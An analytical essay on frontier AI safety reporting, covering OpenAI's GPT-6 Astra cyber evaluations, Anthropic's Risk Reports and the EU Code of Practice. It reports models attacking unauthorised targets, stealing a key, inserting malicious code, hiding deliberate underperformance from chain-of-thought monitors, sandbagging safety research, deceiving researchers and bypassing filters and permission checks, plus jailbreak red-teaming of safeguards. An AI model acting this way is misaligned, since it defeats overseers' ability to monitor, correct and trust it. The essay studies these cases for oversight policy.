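Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8 into working attacks. V8 is a widely used program for running code from web pages. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

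Astra also did much better than Sol on other tests. It succeeded at 10 of 22 challenges modelled on parts of OpenAI's own systems, while Sol succeeded at one. Each model also had four attempts at each of 262 exercises in working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them and Sol 68.7%.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without giving hints. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

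Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

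OpenAI's definition requires a model to defeat "many" hardened systems. The system card describes two such successes in detail, one against a browser and one against an operating system, while Irregular's results on the best-protected targets suggest the model falls short. A stricter reader could have left the rating undecided. Choosing the higher rating was still sensible, because OpenAI regards its tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, and rating a model too high mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience.

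### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI's most prominent figure was Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on a set of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Automated attackers had written the requests to get past the training of older OpenAI models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the comparison overstates Astra's advantage. But OpenAI ran the test without the filters that protect the released product, and half the prompts came from an attacker whose work it had not used in training Astra. Astra still failed to refuse about one prompt in twelve, which is why OpenAI needed the filters as well.

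OpenAI also attacked the model and its filters together. Its automated searches found new ways to get the model to help write attacks, and OpenAI then tried to block those methods. Four private companies found no workaround serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still expects that some general-purpose workarounds exist, and says it aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something without anyone asking it to. To test for this, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol nearly impossible hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to touch. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In a replay of about 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case Astra had taken a secret key from a running service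 and used it to read messages without asking.

The UK institute's results were less reassuring. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra did things such as trying to insert malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and the institute could not yet tell how much that had affected its behaviour. Even so, the institute's new test revealed failures of a kind that OpenAI's planted target had not.

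Apollo had the same difficulty. At one setting, Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time for testing and Astra so often wrote about being tested.

Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra had become much better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. If Astra tried this without being told to, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

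OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rightly put this weakness among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model had broken fewer rules than Sol in tests. This argument is somewhat circular, since a model that can hide its reasoning might also behave better when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI partly conceded the point on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

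### Whether the pause came too late

One criticism of OpenAI is that it should have tightened its controls before August. It had described a Critical level of cyber capability in December 2023 and had treated its released models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. It therefore had about six months' warning that its models might soon reach Critical. Anthropic had used a similar warning to get ASL-3 ready, and OpenAI itself had prepared in 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

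The Hugging Face attack strengthens the criticism. Sol, which was rated High, took part in it, so a model rated below Critical can do real damage during testing. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but it had switched them off for the test. It also admitted on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

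In OpenAI's defence, it could hardly have rated Astra before the model was capable enough to test. It announced its doubt about the rating within a day of forming it, and that speed is hard to fault. It had also tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, before it had the worrying results. The criticism of the controls still seems fair, because they depended on a test result that could arrive only after the model had the ability. An alert threshold like Google's would have started the same work earlier.

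### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model, which had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

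OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout is better evidence that it takes its assessments seriously than anything in the Astra system card, because the company gave up a product about a month from launch. Several academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

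The public can learn less about a cancelled model than a released one, because the developer has no launch to write a system card for. Staff may also keep using the model internally after its release is cancelled. If that model has failed its tests, the company needs the same kinds of controls that OpenAI put on Astra in August.

### What OpenAI reported in November

In November 2026, two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. AI companies increasingly use their models to help with this research, so undisclosed poor work may lead a developer to the wrong conclusions about how safe its next model is.

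In the assessment before release, the UK institute had tested for a related problem, sabotage of safety research, in a simulated AI company. It found none, although doing poor work without admitting it is subtler than sabotage. OpenAI had warned in the system card that it would probably miss deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI had run its tests, made its decision and published its case by 3 September, so the finding does not mean that it released Astra with its assessment unfinished. But the interim safeguards of August were meant to last only until OpenAI settled the cyber rating, and the finding concerned a different kind of fault. If a developer's duties ended when it published the system card, it would not have to tell anyone about a discovery like this one.

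## Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Most system cards describe a model at its release, and developers have no fixed date for telling the public what they learn later. Anthropic has had a schedule for doing so since February 2026. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, it publishes a full Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers several models, including some that Anthropic does not intend to release. Anthropic still publishes a system card on the day it releases a new model, and uses it to record how the model changes the conclusions of the latest full report.

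This saves Anthropic from writing out its whole case for every release. But when a model goes on sale, the fullest account of Anthropic's risks is about older models.

### How the reports came about

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic decided whether each model had crossed a capability threshold, and that decision determined a fixed set of safeguards, such as ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. By early 2026 this had become difficult, and Anthropic (2026) wrote on its page of policy updates that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

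Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when the company finished its main draft and sent it to reviewers. Any long report that goes through review will be somewhat out of date when it appears, and the later policy wrote this lag into its rules.

Version 3 made these experiments routine, but it also dropped Anthropic's commitment to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to publishing its reasoning, including whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The Risk Reports matter more now because outsiders have fewer firm promises to hold the company to.

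### What version 3.4 requires

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It gives Anthropic three occasions to publish.

| Occasion | What Anthropic publishes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A full Risk Report | Three to six months after the last one |
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | No number of days given; Anthropic publishes a system card with each release |
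| Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | 30 days after the determination |

Only two risks count for internal models: misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, and automated research, where AI does so much of the work of top research teams that progress speeds up dramatically.

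A full report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic can add later information but does not promise that it will be complete. If Anthropic took the maximum time allowed, a model released the day after one coverage date would not appear in a full report for about seven months.

The report covers every model on public release at the coverage date. It also covers an unreleased model if staff are using it and its risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. Otherwise Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies, and because the 30-day period starts only once it has decided, it can take as long as it likes. In the next full report, Anthropic must review any decisions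 it has made since the last one to use such models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable.

Between reports, the policy also requires Anthropic to either maintain any safeguard it has described in a Risk Report or track noteworthy departures from it and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. The public may therefore learn of a failure long after it matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers one such case from the August report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report came out while the filters were still off, and the public learned of the problem about four months after it ended. A failure of a safeguard against weapons should have its own reporting deadline, counted in days from its discovery.

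Anthropic may redact a report for legal reasons, to protect commercial secrets or personal privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees get the full text and can object if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer gets the report within a week of Anthropic's board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.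 Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not promise this yet.

Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic largely decides whether one is compulsory, because it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of the February report, METR received five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions.

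### What changed after version 3.0

Version 3.0 had no coverage date, so a report had to include every model that was public when the report was published. Anthropic explained in July that the 30-day allowance would let it be more thorough, because it would not have to add very recent events at short notice.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days the new rule allows. It released a new model, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July. The February rule would have required the August report to cover Opus 5, but the new rule did not.

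Anthropic has also changed which models it compares a new release with. Under version 3.0, these were the models in the most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.4, they are all the models whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, including in a system card. If Anthropic released four models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, the fourth might be far more capable than any model in the last full report but only slightly more capable than the third. The old rule would have required a fresh analysis of the fourth model, but the new one might not. In practice, Anthropic discusses the risks of every new model in its system card, and the next full report should cover any accumulated increase in risk, so the change mainly affects how detailed the analysis is between full reports.

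Other amendments helped outsiders. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose redactions, but it also reduced the number of employees entitled to the full text. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance had received it.

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated research twice. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that the threshold referred to doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic said this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, but the company made the change five weeks before publishing a report that had to apply it.

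### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Three releases in 2026 show how the system works. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.

| Release | Latest full report that day | Age of its information | What the system card added | First full report to cover the model |
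|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | February 2026 | More than three months | Alignment risk "very low"; extra biology safeguards | August 2026, 66 days after release |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | August 2026 | 48 days | Stronger covert abilities; alignment risk still "low" | Due by mid-February 2027 |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | August 2026 | 117 days | Changes to the August alignment argument; METR's findings on capabilities | Due by mid-February 2027 |

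None of the three models appeared in the full report that was current when it went on sale.

To understand the risks of Fable 5, a reader in June needed both the February report and the new system card. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, was also relevant, though it dealt only with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 at first gave the alignment risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. The company corrected it to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days after the release. The inconsistency was an editing error, but it affected the conclusion that most readers would look for.

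Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is the clearest example of assessing a model by recording changes. In August, Anthropic had based its conclusion about misalignment on eight numbered claims. In the September card it went through them and stated which ones the new model affected:

- The first claim was that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The new model was the first to beat Mythos Preview on tests of this, succeeding 1.6 to 2.1 times as often on one of them. Anthropic thought its own monitoring had improved enough to partly make up for this, and left the claim standing.
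- The second claim, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, did not change.
- The evidence for the third and fourth claims, about misalignment that nobody has detected, was slightly weaker, because staff had used the new model for less time than Mythos 5.
- The remaining four claims needed no update.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was still "low". Unlike an ordinary system card, this format lets readers see which step of the argument got weaker, and by roughly how much, without comparing two documents of about 200 pages each. It also required Anthropic to state publicly that some of its evidence had become worse.

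The method is less reliable over a long series of models, because the differences can add up even when each comparison looks reassuring. On biological weapons, Anthropic found only modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5. Three weeks later, it reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that this model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. The total change may still be modest after two such steps but not after ten. For covert abilities, Anthropic partly avoided this problem by comparing the new model with Mythos Preview, which was five months old, as well as with its immediate predecessor. A fixed point of comparison like this should be standard.

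Anthropic also changed its safeguards in ways the full reports had not specified. It gave Fable 5 and its successors wider biology safeguards, although it judged these models to be below its higher weapons threshold. For Opus 5.5, it adopted a "temporarily wider safety margin" in cybersecurity while it worked to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. That margin is an interim safeguard in the sense used here, and a sensible one, but it would be easier to check if Anthropic had given a date or test result at which it would narrow the margin.

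If the system card counts as the completed risk assessment, there was no delay after release for any of the three models. If only a full report counts, the delay was 66 days for Fable 5 and could be as much as 166 days for Fable 5.1. The card seems enough when a model closely resembles one that a full report has already covered. If the model is much more capable, or if part of the earlier argument has failed, a few pages of changes cannot replace a new argument.

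### When "very low" became "low"

Two sets of incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cast doubt on the old argument in the summer of 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that intentionally gave it internet access. In both cases the testers had deliberately turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

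Anthropic took the disclosures into account in its *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August and raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The disclosures came after the report's coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic could have left them for the next report. Axios reported the change the same day the report was published, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

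Anthropic later explained in the Fable 5.1 card that it still believed its arguments probably supported the lower rating, but had raised the rating because it was less certain. It had also chosen the more cautious option when in doubt about Opus 4 in 2025, but that option came with stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to do anything when a rating changes, either to models already in use or to the next one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Fable 5, 18 days after the report.

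The new rating was hard for Anthropic's existing customers to act on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published three weeks before the August report, had relied on the company's finding that Fable 5 posed a very low alignment risk. That finding was now out of date, and the August report did not have to cover Opus 5 because the model had come out too late. The incidents had involved models without their usual safeguards, so there may have been no reason to restrict the public versions. Even so, Anthropic should have to publish a page or two listing every model that a changed rating affects and stating whether each model's safeguards will change and why.

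### Models that only staff use

Periodic reports can cover models that never go on sale and so never get a system card. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains for internal use and testing.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world at the time. It scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing real problems from Anthropic's own engineering work, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. On a broad index of capabilities, Model 2 was only slightly ahead, by what Mowshowitz estimated as about a month of normal progress. If staff were already using it on the coverage date, the public heard of it at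 least 30 days later. With only release-day cards, the public might never have heard of it.

Anthropic reviews models before its staff use them, and the August report has a section on the process. The policy does not list tests that a model must pass first. It leaves the decision to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments based on Anthropic's risk assessments, and relies on the next Risk Report to explain the decision. The main protection for outsiders is therefore an explanation that will come too late if the model has already damaged something or helped to train its successor.

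Early internal use does produce evidence. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model got around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task. A test written in advance might well have missed these cases.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further precaution in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Such research is a sensible place to start, because a flawed model could pass on its faults to the next one or give misleading results that developers then build on.

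Fourteen days is short, but it is about as long as the ten working days METR had to test Mythos 5.1, and much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with OpenAI's Astra. The wait would be more useful if it ended when certain tests were complete, since serious tests can take longer than two weeks. It also fits poorly with the policy's deadline for unreleased models, because Anthropic could begin capabilities research with a new model on day 15 and still have at least two weeks before it had to publish an analysis of that model's risks.

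Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had also disclosed a delay to the main training run for Anthropic's next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage on LessWrong. It describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting the run. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

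Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed, estimating that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown.

The estimate is a fair reason to doubt that six weeks will make much difference to the industry's overall pace. But the delay also lets Anthropic put safeguards in place before the model exists. OpenAI had to move work on Astra to secure systems after it found out how capable the model was. If Anthropic's security does improve by January, a powerful model may run without adequate protection for less time, or not at all.

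No published commitment obliged Anthropic to delay using a model until its risk assessment was finished. The policy requires delays only in particular situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model capable of automating research. Version 3.1 merely confirmed that pausing at other times remains the company's choice.

### Are periodic reports a good substitute?

Anthropic's best argument for periodic risk reports is that frequent deadlines lead to poor testing. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said that the extra time had improved the results. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving their methods. This is Anthropic's own account, and companies prefer longer deadlines.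 But Anthropic admitted at the same time that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, a fault one would expect from a rushed team.

Periodic reports can also cover risks that are not specific to one model. Whether a model could sabotage Anthropic's research depends on the model, how much access it has, and who checks its work. Access and oversight may change without a new release, so a system card written for one release is a poor place to discuss them.

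Mowshowitz's assessment is useful because he began as a sceptic. After reading the 186-page August report, he wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the idea. Anthropic had disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have kept private. He still had several objections.

One of Mowshowitz's objections was the age of the information. He wrote that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The objection is stronger for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released almost four months after the coverage date. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes that model's alignment section as a "delta", a list of changes to the argument in the August report. By then, a reader needed the August report and the cards for three later models to see the whole case.

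He also thought it odd that the report's main threat models left out cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in its system cards, under a separate framework it uses to comply with regulations, and appears not to regard them as catastrophic enough on their own. The omission is hard to defend after the summer of 2026. Cyber incidents had led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating, and OpenAI had just held back Astra because of its cyber abilities. The report should include the full case on cyberattacks alongside the other threats.

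Mowshowitz also objects to the moving thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but thinks it should need much better reasons to do so, especially when a decision is pending. Changing thresholds matters more for Anthropic than for a company with ordinary system cards, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also helps determine whether it must arrange an outside review when the Trust has not requested one. The Trust could have requested a review of the August report anyway but did not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time.

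The Trust's power is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, since that requires no change to the policy. The staleness could be reduced almost as easily. Anthropic could keep a public page listing its current rating for each risk, the models it covers, and every change since the last full report, and update the page on the day of each release. The full report could then stay on its slower schedule, and readers would not have to piece together Anthropic's current view from four long documents.

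## The European Union's 15-day interim report

Anthropic wrote its own reporting schedule and has already loosened parts of it, whereas the EU's Code of Practice sets one deadline for every developer that signs its safety chapter. The official text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, a full, confidential account of the model's risks and safeguards, by the time it puts the model on the market. Measure 7.7 lets the developer deliver this report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if it sends a shorter interim report "without delay" and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

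The Code contains no test of good faith and no procedure for requesting the extra time. It also places no restriction on the model, so the developer can sell it to anyone from the first day. Other parts of the chapter rule out using the three weeks to finish testing. If they didn't, these omissions would be a serious gap.

### What the Office receives, and when

| Part of the Model Report | Contents | Can it arrive late? |
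|---|---|---|
| Reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and with what safety margin; the foreseeable conditions in which this would stop being true; how it made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it | No |
| Changes in the wider risk landscape (7.5) | Developments the Office should know about, such as a much cheaper way of training models | No |
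| Description of the model (7.1) | Its design, abilities, expected uses and different versions; the rules the developer wants it to follow | Yes |
| Assessment and safeguards (7.3) | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test; safety and security measures; plans for the next six months | Yes |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for having no external evaluators | Yes |

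The interim report therefore gives the Office the developer's conclusion and reasoning without the test results. The Office might learn on release day that a developer considers its model's biological risks acceptable, but not see the test scores until three weeks later. The interim report must also explain how outside evaluators' work affected the decision, although the evaluators' own reports can follow with the rest.

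Requiring Measure 7.5 this early makes sense because it covers news that could affect other companies' models or the Office's own work. One example in the Code is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which makes monitoring less effective. OpenAI's finding that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor would probably also fall under this measure.

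### Whether testing can wait too

Measure 1.2 requires a developer to carry out the full assessment, including deciding whether the risks are acceptable, "at least before placing the model on the market". Measure 4.2 also allows a developer to proceed only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The interim rule in Measure 7.7 postpones the date on which the Office receives the report, but does not change the deadline for the assessment.

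The Code (Samwald et al.) supports this reading. It gives at least 20 business days as an example, not a minimum, of an appropriate period for most kinds of evaluation. By that standard, a team that started on release day could not do the work properly in 15. The same standard applies to outside evaluators, and both Apollo Research, with three days to test Astra, and METR, with ten working days to test Mythos 5.1, had much less time.

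Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the Code existed, but it shows how the rule would apply. If Google had finished its severe-risk tests before the release, an interim report would have excused the first three weeks of the 34 days between the release and the published results. Releasing the model before finishing those tests would have broken the Code, however quickly the report followed.

A developer can release a model before determining whether it crosses a capability threshold, provided the developer first adds safeguards strong enough for the higher level of danger and judges the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. The developer cannot release the model and then use the 15 days to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

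It is less clear whether the report may still be unfinished on release day. Under Commitment 7, which introduces the reporting rules, the developer commits to "creating" the Model Report before the model goes on the market, while Measure 7.7 allows a delay in "providing" it. On a strict reading, the report must exist by release day, and the developer gets extra time only to deliver it. But a developer with a finished report would hardly need three weeks, except perhaps to get internal approval. The purpose given in Measure 7.7 is to make it easier to put a model on the market, which suggests that the drafters expected some writing to continue after release.

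The Office cannot confirm from an interim report alone that the developer has finished testing. A developer could run a late test in the second week and include it in the full report without disclosing that it was late. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and provide it on request, so the Office can check that way. It would be simpler to require every interim report to list the tests and their completion dates, which would take about a page for a developer that has finished them.

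### Updating the report

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, but the Code doesn't specify a number of days. Once the developer has approved the update internally, it has five business days to send it, and it can also use the 15-day delay for updates.

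The rule is stricter when the developer changes the model on purpose. If the change requires an updated report, the developer must complete that report and a full assessment before offering the changed model to customers. Such changes can include further training, new tools, or more computing power for each answer.

GPT-5.4 Pro is probably GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computing power behind each answer. If the extra power materially changed what the model could do, the Code required OpenAI to have either an assessment that already covered the stronger version or a new one before release. The Code also calls for testers to vary the amount of computing power when they try to draw out a model's full abilities, so a good assessment of the Thinking version might have been enough. OpenAI may have explained this to the AI Office in March 2026, but the public would not know.

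Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to things such as tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model for every risk the developer has identified.

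The first exception removes most of the pointless paperwork, since a model that nobody has altered usually needs no scheduled update. The remaining updates mainly check whether small changes, each too minor to require an update on its own, have added up over six months.

The second exception can leave a model without that check. Suppose a developer last reported on model A on 1 February and has since made a series of small improvements to it. An update is due on 1 August, but the developer plans to release the stronger model B on 25 August, so it skips the update. It releases B on time and keeps selling A as the cheaper option. If A no longer counts as one of the developer's most capable models, the six-monthly duty no longer applies to it, and the developer doesn't have to make a scheduled assessment of A's accumulated changes, even if A still has more users than B.

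The exception is defensible because testers' time is probably better spent on B, and if B is acceptably safe, the weaker A will often be safe too. But that inference holds only if A's safeguards are as good as B's. A developer might build new filters for B and leave the old ones on A, which could make A easier to misuse than B. The developer must still monitor A until withdrawing it, and must update the report if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds. These duties depend on somebody noticing a problem, whereas testers would look for problems in a scheduled assessment.

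A developer could also skip an update because it plans to release a new model, then cancel the release. The Code sets no new date for the update when that happens. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. This left no gap, because the first six-monthly update for GPT-6 Astra was not due until March 2027. Had an update been due in September, OpenAI could have skipped it for a model that was never released. A better rule would postpone the update by a month instead of cancelling it, and would let the developer meet the duty by stating in the new model's report whether its case for the older model still holds.

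### Relying on an earlier model

A developer can avoid some of the work by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, called the "safe reference model". Either the earlier model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, or the model must have gone on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know the earlier model well and have no other good reason to doubt its safety.

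The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk the developer compares. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. On a set of quick tests, the model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The developer has to leave a margin for error in the comparison.

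The main benefit is that the developer no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the published summary of the Model Report. These exemptions are sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. They would not have helped with Astra, which was far better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

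The Code does not appear to prohibit using a model that qualified by comparison as the reference for the next one, provided it has been through the full process. Small differences between successive models can therefore add up, as they can in Anthropic's system cards. Developers should have to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

The longest delay in this part of the Code comes from a separate rule on reference models. If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that it is unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on sale during that time unless the developer concludes that its risks are no longer acceptable. Unlike under Measure 7.7, parts of the assessment itself are missing while people use the model. Six months is hard to justify given that 20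 business days is enough for most evaluations under the Code.

The two routes also cause a problem together. Measure 7.3 covers a developer's case for treating a model as similarly safe, and Measure 7.4 covers its reasons for having no outside evaluators. Both can arrive late, so for three weeks the Office might know that no outsider had tested a model without knowing why.

### The argument over paperwork

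Industry objected to the reporting burden throughout the drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called a proposal for six-monthly reports on companies' safety frameworks "not risk-based". It warned that the proposal would divert safety engineers and researchers to writing redundant documents, and argued for updates only after a major change in a model's risks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* made a similar complaint about demands on "finite risk management resources".

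On 3 July 2025, a week before the final text came out, 46 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. When the text appeared, the trade association CCIA Europe still called the burden "disproportionate" (*AI Act*, 2025).

By then the drafters had made some concessions. The final Code asks developers to review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if something has undermined them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI stakeholders had helped design the Code and that it matched their needs, as IAPP reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

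Under the Code's opening principles, which give the drafters' reasons, a report's detail should be proportionate to the risk, developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and smaller companies can write less. But a model's abilities and uses change after release, so one report cannot cover the whole time it is in use. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. They warned that the Act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changed it.

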